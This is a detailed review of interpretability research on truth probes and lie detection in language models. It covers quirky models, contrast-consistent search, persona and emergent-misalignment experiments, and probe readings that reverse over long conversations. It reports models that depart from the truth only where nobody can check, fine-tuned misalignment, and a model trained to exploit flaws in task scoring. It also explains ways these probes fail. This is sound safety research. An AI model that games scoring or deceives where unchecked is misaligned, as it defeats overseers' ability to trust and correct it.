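The result does not depend on the transformer architecture. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent network that compresses the preceding text into a running state instead of attending to every earlier token. Six kinds of probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached average AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78 on Bob's hard ones. The best, difference-in-means, scored 0.78, compared with 0.75 on a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data, but it was close to chance on modular addition and squaring.

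Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without determining the right answers. They collected a probe's outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them, and measured how far each new case lay from the curve's centre. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It performed worst on tasks where the two characters behaved similarly, so it was probably not just detecting Bob's name.

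Later results were less consistent. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports very high AUROCs on arithmetic but mixed results on other tasks, and worse results on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B. Detection was poor on the sentiment task, even though changing the name in the prompt strongly affected the model's answers. Two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve, but given these results, an auditor has little reason to assume that the original figure will hold elsewhere.

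### Why Bob may be an easy case

A quirky model can give a character's wrong answer while the right one remains readable in its activations. How far this applies to Aristotle depends on how similar he is to Bob, and there are several reasons to think he is a harder case.

In the five arithmetic tasks, Bob's rule refers to the correct result. To recognise "the true sum with its first digit raised by one", a model presumably has to compute the true sum first, so it is no surprise that a probe can find it. By contrast, a model can say, as Aristotle, that the Sun orbits the Earth without first working out that the Earth orbits the Sun. The hemisphere task is better evidence about such cases because Bob's rule uses only the longitude, so the model could answer without considering whether the city is in the north. The probes still recovered most of the gap on this task.

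The prompts about hemispheres, capitals, populations and authors ask whether Bob *thinks* something is true. A model that gives Bob's opinion is therefore answering correctly, much as a historian does when describing Aristotle's cosmology. But in the arithmetic tasks, Bob's name appears just before the answer, as if he were speaking. The hemisphere task avoids the problem with arithmetic, but it is less like role-play.

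Bob also has no worldview, because each quirky model learned one task and Bob's mistake on that task doesn't have to fit with anything else he believes. Fine-tuning tied the mistake to a keyword, whereas a chat model can play Aristotle using what it learned in pretraining. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural mechanisms and that Bob's knowledge didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They consider it implausible that a base model keeps a representation of what the actress Jennifer Aniston knows active in most contexts.

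The experimenters used their knowledge of the truth to label Alice's answers and to score the probes on Bob's. They also assumed that the model is truthful wherever people can check it. Mallen and colleagues note that a model might instead always rely on a process that doesn't track the truth but departs from it only where nobody can check. The probes would then have no truthful examples to learn from.

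A probe can detect information that the model does not use. To test for this, Mallen and colleagues reversed the activations along each probe's direction and measured the effect on the model's answers. Difference-in-means directions had much larger effects than logistic regression directions. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means probes transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the disturbance may grow as it passes through the remaining layers, which would make a small effect in the middle layers hard to interpret.

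### Searching for knowledge without labels

Supervised probes need labels, and nobody can supply reliable ones for questions beyond human knowledge. To get around this, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

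CCS takes a set of yes-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions. Since the most obvious difference between the two is the final word, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the statement is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

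consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. For example, if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency penalty is 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.04.

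Neither penalty uses correct answers, but the method worked fairly well. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the data. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also began prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions, which makes a model more likely to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could track the truth when the context encouraged the model to give false answers.

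Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS objective does not require truth at all. Their proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions, and Aristotle's opinions make a convenient example. Let h be 1 if Aristotle would answer "yes" to a question and 0 if he would answer "no", and suppose that a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

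consistency penalty = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

and the confidence penalty is also 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. A probe that reports Aristotle's opinion on every question therefore gets a perfect score. So does one that reports the model's own view, or whether the question has an even number of letters.

CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". To evaluate it, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy. This requires knowing some correct answers, though they describe a possible way to do without them.

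The theorem does not determine which of these probes CCS will find in practice. That depends on which properties are most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

### When the search finds a character's opinion

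Farquhar and colleagues tested that assumption by adding other prominent features. They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive when applied to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of its training runs, which differed only in their random starting points, learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

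They next replaced the random words with the opinion of a character, also called Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert whom everybody copies and stated her opinion of the review. They chose that opinion at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review itself.

In the experiment closest to role-play, Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text after seeing several examples of Alice's answers. The prompt never gave her opinion on the final question. Alice was right about everything except companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the 50 CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while CCS remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

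Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the film-review experiment, the probe may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, which would require no representation of Alice's beliefs. The company experiment is harder to explain that way, because Alice's answer to the final question does not appear in the text.

These results are compatible with those from the quirky models. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations encoded the truth as well as the distraction. The results of the unsupervised methods differed because of their training data. Mallen and colleagues found that CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers if it had trained only on Alice's prompts. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on her easy questions, but only 15% when trained on both characters' questions at every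 level of difficulty. If an auditor runs CCS on a mixture of speakers, it may find who is speaking, or what that speaker thinks, instead of what is true. Long conversations have also caused CCS to fail.

Additional logical constraints might exclude words like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt these constraints would exclude characters, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns has argued that a model contains only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because they expect a model that predicts internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

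### Whether a probe can read beliefs at all

In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised the more general objection that neither labels nor logical consistency can ensure that a probe has found what a model believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe trained on uncontroversial statements may have learned "commonly believed" instead of "true", a problem Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged. They took six probes trained on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, and five did worse than chance. When they tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, its penalties were very low, but its accuracy was only between 50% and 57%.

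Their argument about consistency applies to any method that looks for probabilities that obey logical rules. For a statement x and any other property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

The property "x is true and Aristotle accepted it" passes the same negation test as "x is true". Requiring a probe to satisfy more rules of probability would exclude some such properties, but far from all. A CCS probe's output also doesn't measure how confident the model is. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its penalty by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, even if the model barely leans one way.

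Levinstein and Herrmann think that tracking the truth could well help a model predict text, and that whether a given model does so is largely an empirical question, so they do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Their objection concerns how to identify beliefs. The best reply is to concede that no training objective for a probe singles out belief, and to rely on later tests. Researchers can name another property that the probe might track, find cases where it differs from truth, and see which one the probe follows. Marks and Tegmark tested the probability of text in this way, and Mallen and colleagues tested the answer that a model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources of information, as long as it makes different mistakes.

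This reply only works against alternatives that someone has tested. The quirky models are good evidence that a probe can distinguish the truth from a keyword-triggered mistake, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish the truth from the beliefs of a character like Aristotle, whose errors support one another and whom the model can play without fine-tuning.

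## Truth probes on a model that plays a historical figure

Sturgeon and colleagues measured what happens to truth probes when a model plays a historical figure, a harder test than Bob. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central experiments on Qwen 3 8B.

The personas are historical because the record shows what people of the past got wrong. It is fairly clear what an educated Victorian thought about light, but nobody can be certain what a fictional character like Voldemort believes. Ten of the 15 personas are real people, including Herodotus, Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, which reduce the influence of any one person's biography.

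For each persona, Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 short statements in each of several categories. Four of them matter here, with examples for Darwin:

- *Era-believed* statements are false, but the persona would have accepted them (the luminiferous aether transmits light).
- *Era-false* statements are false, and the persona would have rejected them too (the Sun orbits the Earth).
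- *Era-true* statements are true, and the persona would have accepted them (species evolve by natural selection).
- *Era-disbelieved* statements are true, but the persona would have rejected them (the continents drift).

The main comparison is between two kinds of false statements on matching topics: era-believed statements, which were accepted in the figure's time, and era-false statements, which had already been rejected by then. If a persona changes only what the model says, a truth probe should give both kinds similar scores. If the model takes on Darwin's beliefs, the claim that light travels through an aether should score higher than the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

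### Four ways to give a model a persona

The simplest way to make a model play a historical figure is to use a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt can give the figure's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.

Another way to make a model play a historical figure is to give it facts about the figure without the name. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into Llama's context as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method with up to 32 facts about each of their figures.

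The other two ways change the model's parameters. In persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. They also used a more thorough procedure from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*:

1. Researchers write a *constitution*, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
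2. A second model, the teacher, answers many prompts while following the constitution. The model in training answers the same prompts without it.
3. Training then makes the teacher's answers more probable and the model's own answers less probable, a technique called direct preference optimisation.
4. The model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself. Further training on this text teaches it details that the constitution left out.

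Maiya and colleagues claim that the result is a new default character rather than superficial role-play. In their tests, this character held up better than one set by a system prompt when they tried to make the model drop it.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the models adopted the personas by asking for their name, birthplace, era and so on. With a system prompt, 100% of Llama's answers fitted the persona, and after persona fine-tuning 98.4% did. With 32 biographical facts, only about half did. The model nearly always recognised the more famous figures but never recognised some of the obscure ones, so the average results for this method include personas the model had not adopted.

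For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They used *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, in this case by training on bad medical advice. After this training, about 6% of the Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from zero. The researchers probed these models with 13 categories of paired true and false statements, including conspiracy theories, denials of historical atrocities, and ordinary facts as controls.

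### Lift and the protection gap

The results use two measures on different scales. *Calibrated lift* measures how far a set of false statements has moved towards the region where true statements lie. Let F be a probe's average score on statements known to be false and T its average on statements known to be true. Then

calibrated score = (raw score − F) / (T − F)

so an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The lift is the calibrated score after the intervention minus the calibrated score before it. A lift of +0.25 means that the statements have moved a quarter of the distance from false to true.

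The *protection gap* compares two changes in the raw score:

protection gap = (change for era-believed statements) − (change for era-false statements)

When a probe's score is split up as earlier, the average shift a(p) cancels out of the gap, leaving the difference in r(s, p) between the two kinds of statement. The gap is therefore useful for detecting an effect specific to the persona's beliefs. But it does not show whether the model has come to treat those beliefs as true, since it can be positive even if both scores fall. At layer 30 of Llama, for instance, the system prompts lowered the scores of era-believed statements by 0.91 and those of era-false statements by 1.88.

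Those layer-30 figures also need caution because the probes may not work at that layer inside a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain sentences and applied them to sentences in a chat, so they tested whether the probes could still separate ordinary true and false statements there. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 on Qwen, but it fell to chance between layers 24 and 30 of Llama. The layer-56 results are therefore much more trustworthy, though several of the paper's supporting analyses use layer 30.

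At layer 56, the protection gap was +0.46 with 32 biographical facts, +0.56 with character training, +0.86 with a system prompt and +0.93 with persona fine-tuning. The gap was positive for every persona under every method except character training, where one of the 15 personas was an exception. The fine-tuned models were evaluated with a persona's system prompt in place, and a prompt alone produced nearly the same gap, so the 300 training examples may have added very little.

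On the calibrated scale, the effect of persona fine-tuning looks small. Era-believed statements ended at +0.43, up only 0.05 from about +0.38 before the model had any persona, while era-true statements stood at +0.86. The starting score is itself a problem for lie detection. The probe already placed these old errors more than a third of the way to the truth, so a threshold that works for "Chicago is in Canada" could miss many of them with or without a persona.

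Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. Llama's lift on false statements about historical evil was +0.28, the average of +0.29 for denying atrocities and +0.27 for praising those who committed them. Its lift on ordinary facts was +0.01. Qwen 3 8B had a smaller lift on the statements about historical evil, at +0.15.

Character training on Llama produced a difference of +0.124 between era-believed and era-false statements on the calibrated scale at layer 30. The paper reports this difference as if it were the lift, and places it between the figures for persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment. At layer 56 the difference was +0.201, compared with −0.029 for persona fine-tuning, so character training had the larger effect on this measure, although its protection gap on the raw scale was smaller. Neither character training figure can be ranked directly against the +0.28 for emergent misalignment.

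### Standing by a claim and reasoning from it

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested belief through behaviour, using tests adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which examines how deeply a model believes false facts that researchers have given it. The original tests check whether a model uses a false fact in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it the way it represents genuine knowledge. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and defend it in a debate.

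Slocum and colleagues also tested system prompts that argued for false facts. For each fact, they had a model write 20 highly persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. On Llama 3.3 70B, truth probes then mostly scored the false fact as true and the real one as false, except where the false fact was absurd. Yet the model often gave up the false fact when challenged. A probe alone would therefore have misled the researchers, because a system prompt can reverse a probe's classifications without producing a stable belief, as some long conversations also can. The historical prompts had a weaker effect, perhaps because they described a person and did not argue for particular falsehoods.

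Sturgeon and colleagues used simpler versions of the behavioural tests. In the first, they inserted a false claim into the conversation as though the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the answer stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true. They ran each exchange once.

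| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Calibrated lift | Difference between era-believed and era-false, calibrated, layer 56 | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | −0.029 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | — | +0.201 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | — | 56% | 82% |

In one exchange, the fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether while staying in character, saying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Across the persona-tuned models, era-true statements were defended 64.9% of the time and era-believed ones only 14.2% of the time. Darwin's system prompt described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, which could explain his withdrawal, but modesty should have affected both kinds of statement about equally, since the real figures would have accepted both.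 The most natural explanation for the gap is that the models' modern knowledge still influenced which statements the characters would defend. This comparison is some of the best evidence for shared beliefs under light role-play.

Character training mostly removed that hesitation. The models defended era-believed claims 62.3% of the time but era-false claims only 13.5% of the time, so they were not defending claims regardless of content. On Qwen, character training raised the defence rate for era-believed claims to 41.6%, compared with 17.3% after persona fine-tuning.

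The 56% for emergent misalignment is harder to interpret because it covers all 13 categories, including the ordinary facts. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates even in those control categories, with statements such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to a general rigidity, but the rigidity was oddly selective, since the Llama model defended true statements only 35% of the time. A model with a changed worldview might behave like this, but so might a model playing someone who misleads people and sees no reason to defend the truth.

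Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the probe scores with the behavioural results for each statement. In persona-tuned models, statements with higher probe scores at layer 30 were more likely to survive the challenge, with a correlation of 0.21. They take this as evidence that the two methods support each other, but the relationship is weak and accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The misaligned models showed no such relationship within each category of statements.

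### What happens to the truth direction

An auditor who has trained a probe on the original model needs to know whether it still works after further training. One check is to train another probe on the changed model and measure the cosine between the two directions. For persona fine-tuning, the paper reports a cosine of 0.97 at layer 30, with plain sentences and no persona prompt, and 0.82 at layer 56. It compares the 0.97 with the 0.58 for emergent misalignment, which is from layer 56. The fairer comparison uses layer 56 throughout, where the cosine is 0.82 for persona fine-tuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for character training.

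The truth directions moved much less under persona fine-tuning than under the deeper methods, but character training rotated the direction even further than emergent misalignment did. Rotation is therefore not specific to emergent misalignment, and a low cosine similarity between probes is only weak evidence that beliefs changed. Sturgeon and colleagues used the original probe for prompts and biographical facts because these leave the model's parameters unchanged.

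If the retrained probes are right, an auditor relying on the old probe would have overestimated one shift in the changed models and almost missed another. Under emergent misalignment, the old probe measured a lift of +0.48 on Llama's denials of atrocities, compared with +0.29 from a retrained probe. For character training, the old probe measured a difference of only +0.04 between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 56, compared with +0.201 from the retrained one.

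Most of the problem with character training came from a change in the scale of the probe's scores. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction but recalculated the average scores for true and false statements on the trained model, the difference rose to +0.39 and was positive for all 15 personas. The old direction still carried the relevant information, even with a cosine of 0.40, but a given score no longer meant the same thing, so the shared threshold failed more than the shared direction did.

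Both retraining and recalibration need reliable labels. Sturgeon and colleagues used Marks and Tegmark's statements, whose truth or falsity nobody disputes. They also had to assume that the changed model still represents those statements as people do. If fine-tuning had made a model believe that Chicago is in Canada, the ordinary labels would train a probe to count "Chicago is in the United States" as true, even though the model disbelieves it.

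That assumption seems reasonable for the main misaligned Llama model, since its scores on ordinary facts hardly moved. It seems weaker for a version trained on three harmful datasets, which gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. That version's lift on historical evil was +0.51, but part of this came from a general shift that also raised scores on the control statements. The problem is worse when the auditor wants to know what a model believes about its own goals. Nobody has a set of verified statements about this, so the auditor has to train the probe on ordinary facts and hope that the direction carries over.

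### Belief or plausibility

The concern that the probes track likelihood instead of belief applies especially to the protection gap. A prompt about Darwin makes talk of the aether more likely whether or not it changes what the model represents as true, so a probe sensitive to likelihood would produce the same gap. General plausibility can't fully explain the gap, because era-believed and era-false statements had almost the same average scores before the model adopted a persona.

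The paper's control experiments replaced each figure's biographical facts with other text and were meant to isolate the effect of the persona. On Llama, the figure's own facts produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, and neutral encyclopaedia facts produced about +0.35. Facts drawn at random from the other figures' lives produced +0.67, so roughly three-quarters of the gap appeared without a consistent historical person in the context. On Qwen, only the figure's own facts produced a positive gap. The paper's claim that the controls "do not reproduce the effect" holds for Qwen but is too strong for Llama.

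Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, and its results are a better argument against the plausibility explanation. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The activations therefore contained information about which errors belonged to the era, largely separate from what the truth probe measured, as the mixed case predicts. However, superseded theories and invented falsehoods may differ in wording, and the probe could have picked up some of that difference.

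For character training, removing this era direction from the activations left 61% of the difference at layer 56 of Llama, and the difference was still positive for every persona. Greater sensitivity to old ideas therefore doesn't fully explain the shift, although a probe that responds to plausibility in some other way could still produce it.

### Selecting a character or changing a worldview

Sturgeon and colleagues propose that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview. In their forum summary, they guess that models are "very good at pretending to be wrong", but that some training changes how models represent the facts.

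For light role-play, their reading fits the results well. A persona-tuned model withdraws its false claims under mild pressure, and it does not seem to reject the truths that its character would have rejected. A sincere Victorian would accept the aether but also doubt continental drift. At layer 56, persona fine-tuning lowered the scores of era-disbelieved statements by only 0.039 relative to era-true ones on the calibrated scale. Character training lowered them by 0.146, and its models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The corresponding result for prompts and biographical facts comes from layer 30, where finding no effect is very weak evidence that there is none. The era-disbelieved and era-true statements were also not matched by topic.

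The main evidence for a changed worldview under emergent misalignment is how far the effect spread. Bad medical advice does not mention the Holocaust, yet denial of historical atrocities was the category with the largest lift in all three misaligned models. This category also provides the clearest evidence because it is mostly a matter of fact, whereas in many of the others the "true" half of a pair could simply be the morally better position. Even there, the lift was +0.29, less than a third of the distance from false to true.

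The amount of training does not explain the difference between emergent misalignment and role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to be Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, using the same number of examples and the same settings as for emergent misalignment. The Lovelace model had a lift of +0.17 and defended 3.3% of its claims, compared with +0.44 and 45.8% for the misaligned model. Another misaligned Llama model, the main one, was trained on the same number of examples and had a lift of +0.28. Since two such models can differ by 0.16, small differences in lift are weak evidence that one method has a different effect from another.

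A rival explanation is that emergent misalignment also selects a character. Under the persona selection model, training on dangerous medical advice favours the sort of person who would give it and who may well hold other ugly views. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, describe emergent misalignment as a change of persona. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice and found that the rate of unsafe answers within the training topic closely predicted the rate in other topics. After medical training, a single relationship between the rates for medical and do-it-yourself questions held across all five models, with an R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit). Unsafe answers spread less to other topics when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three.

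Mukherjee and colleagues defined a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour and measured only behaviour, so their results cannot show what the models represented as true. They do show that a broad change in behaviour can follow a regular pattern that a persona describes well. If a model gained a new default character with different beliefs, it would have both a newly selected character and a changed worldview. These two explanations conflict only if selecting a character never changes how the model represents the facts, and the results for character training suggest that it sometimes does.

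The apparent difference could also arise because the two kinds of training take effect under different prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues trained and tested the fine-tuned historical personas with a system prompt naming the figure, so what the model learned could be limited to that prompt. The bad medical advice named no character, so training on it could change the model's default character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. In one experiment, researchers first trained a model to respond under a persona prompt as it would by default, then trained it under the same prompt to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Making the persona more like the default caused the bad behaviour to spread more widely. For a persona called Competitor, a measure of how far the behaviour was confined to the persona prompt fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

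A better comparison would therefore involve a historical persona that emerges without a prompt naming it. Betley and colleagues reported such a case in 2025. They fine-tuned models to give an archaic name when asked for a bird species, and the training led a model to act like someone living in the nineteenth century, even on topics far removed from birds. The training examples contained no biography and no instruction to play a role.

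The bird-names result is evidence about the model's behaviour, but it does not show whether the model also began to represent nineteenth-century errors as true. Truth probes could help answer that, but they read a model's activations, and outside researchers cannot access those of GPT-4.1, where the effect is clearest. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a broad nineteenth-century persona in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen 3 8B.

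## Truth probes over the course of a conversation

Sturgeon and colleagues scored isolated statements, so the character had not yet said anything about those claims. In a longer conversation, the model also processes its own earlier replies, which may commit it to claims that the Assistant would reject. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested truth probes under these conditions. When a conversation changed the model's answers on a topic, the probe's readings reversed too.

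### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. Since "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, favouring one word does not improve a probe's accuracy. The generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Separate question sets cover the topic of each conversation.

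The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and recorded its activations at the answer token. This let them compare how the model represented the right and wrong answers, regardless of which it would have given. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to separate correct from incorrect answers, and kept the rest for testing.

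They summarise the results with a *margin score*. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the correct and incorrect answers. Then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in a set. If the correct answer to a question scores +2 and the incorrect one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. A shift that raises both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the ranking has reversed. The margin is a total, though, and a few strongly reversed questions can outweigh many weakly correct ones.

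### Opposite day

The first test was a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model complies, claiming that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

Before the script, the probe cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to science questions outside its training set. The announcement alone weakened the separation considerably. The two examples reversed it, so wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones. An ethics probe, trained the same way on questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both results appeared again on Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

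Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this probe never tracked truth. The model is normally supposed to give the correct answer, but on opposite day it is supposed to give the wrong one, so a probe for expected behaviour would reverse exactly as this one did.

They therefore trained a more robust probe. Each generic question appeared both in an empty context and after the opposite-day script, labelled with its real answer in both cases. A direction that tracks expected behaviour would misclassify the opposite-day examples, so training had to produce a different one. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on held-out generic questions inside the conversations they planned to study, an advantage that an auditor usually couldn't give it.

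The new training rules out only one confusion, and the probe could still be tracking what the current speaker believes instead of what is true. Somebody playing the opposite-day game still knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, so both explanations fit all the training labels equally well.

### Reversals on the topic of the conversation

Lampinen and colleagues next tested the probe at successive points in two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had produced neither, but the researchers replayed the text as though it had, changing the speaker's name to match.

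On generic questions, the sturdier probe's margin stayed roughly constant. On questions about the topic, it started positive and ended negative in both conversations. By the end, the probe ranked "yes" above "no" for questions like "Do you experience qualia?", although Lampinen and colleagues counted "no" as the factual answer. (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

The model's own answers changed in much the same way. These are the percentages it answered correctly, not the accuracy of the probe:

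| Questions | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | — |
| Chakras | 77.8% | — | — | 0% |

A confused model would have got about half the chakra questions right, so a score of 0% means that it consistently answered in line with the conversation. The errors also spread a little beyond the topic. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which it had called itself a god.

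The probe and the answers moved together, which is a problem for lie detection. A truth probe adds information beyond the model's answers only if it can differ from them, and on these topics it ended up matching the false answers. Reading a different layer does not help in Gemma, where the reversal is present as soon as factuality becomes readable, at around layers 24 to 26, and persists through the later layers. In the quirky models, middle layers mostly avoided this problem.

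Lampinen and colleagues also reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The probe readings reversed in a similar way, so the effect does not depend on giving the model replies it did not write.

### Roles, stories and model size

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings began to change with each speaker, favouring whichever side the model was arguing at the time.

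The effect of the chakra conversation could also be partly reversed. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange in which the user tells the model it has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything wrong with its replies, and the model criticises what it said. The margin on chakra questions then moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become reliably positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions fell, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

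Fiction had much less effect when the conversation presented it as fiction, with the user asking for a story and the model writing one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and that shares the tested model's name, changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. Mentioning a false claim at length is therefore not enough, and the model apparently has to make the claim itself.

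The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that small models may be worse at using a long context, so this is not clear evidence that scale itself has an effect. Even so, good results on a small model give little reassurance about a larger one.

CCS, which needs no labels, did worse than the supervised probe. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a conversation, many of those runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

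They also tried to steer the model's answers by adding a direction to its activations. They used a direction read just before the answer, which in an empty context pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction pushed its answers to chakra questions towards "no". On consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may have the opposite effect in another.

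### Why the historical figures gave a different result

When prompted to be Darwin, Llama 3.3 70B spoke as Darwin, but its truth-probe readings hardly changed. Both experiments found a shift toward the character's views, but the shift was large enough to reverse the ranking of true and false only in the conversations. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain this difference.

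Sturgeon and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models, so the results might differ simply because Gemma is more changeable. Von Klinski and colleagues provide the best evidence against this, because they also tested Gemma 3 27B. They trained their probe, like the sturdier one of Lampinen and colleagues, on examples that include an instruction to give the wrong answer. They then placed true and false answers after the same one-line persona prompt, such as an instruction to be a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, and the probe ranked them with an average AUROC of 0.900 over 15 personas. Its lowest score was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, which means it still ranked true answers above false ones more often than not. Similar probes on the same model therefore kept working after a persona prompt but failed over a long conversation.

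**Readout position.** Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read the answer in the model's turn. A model might treat the two differently, since its persona isn't asserting what the user says. But when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the model's turn, the results changed little. Von Klinski and colleagues also read their probe in the model's turn. Position alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although nobody has checked whether it matters more after a long conversation.

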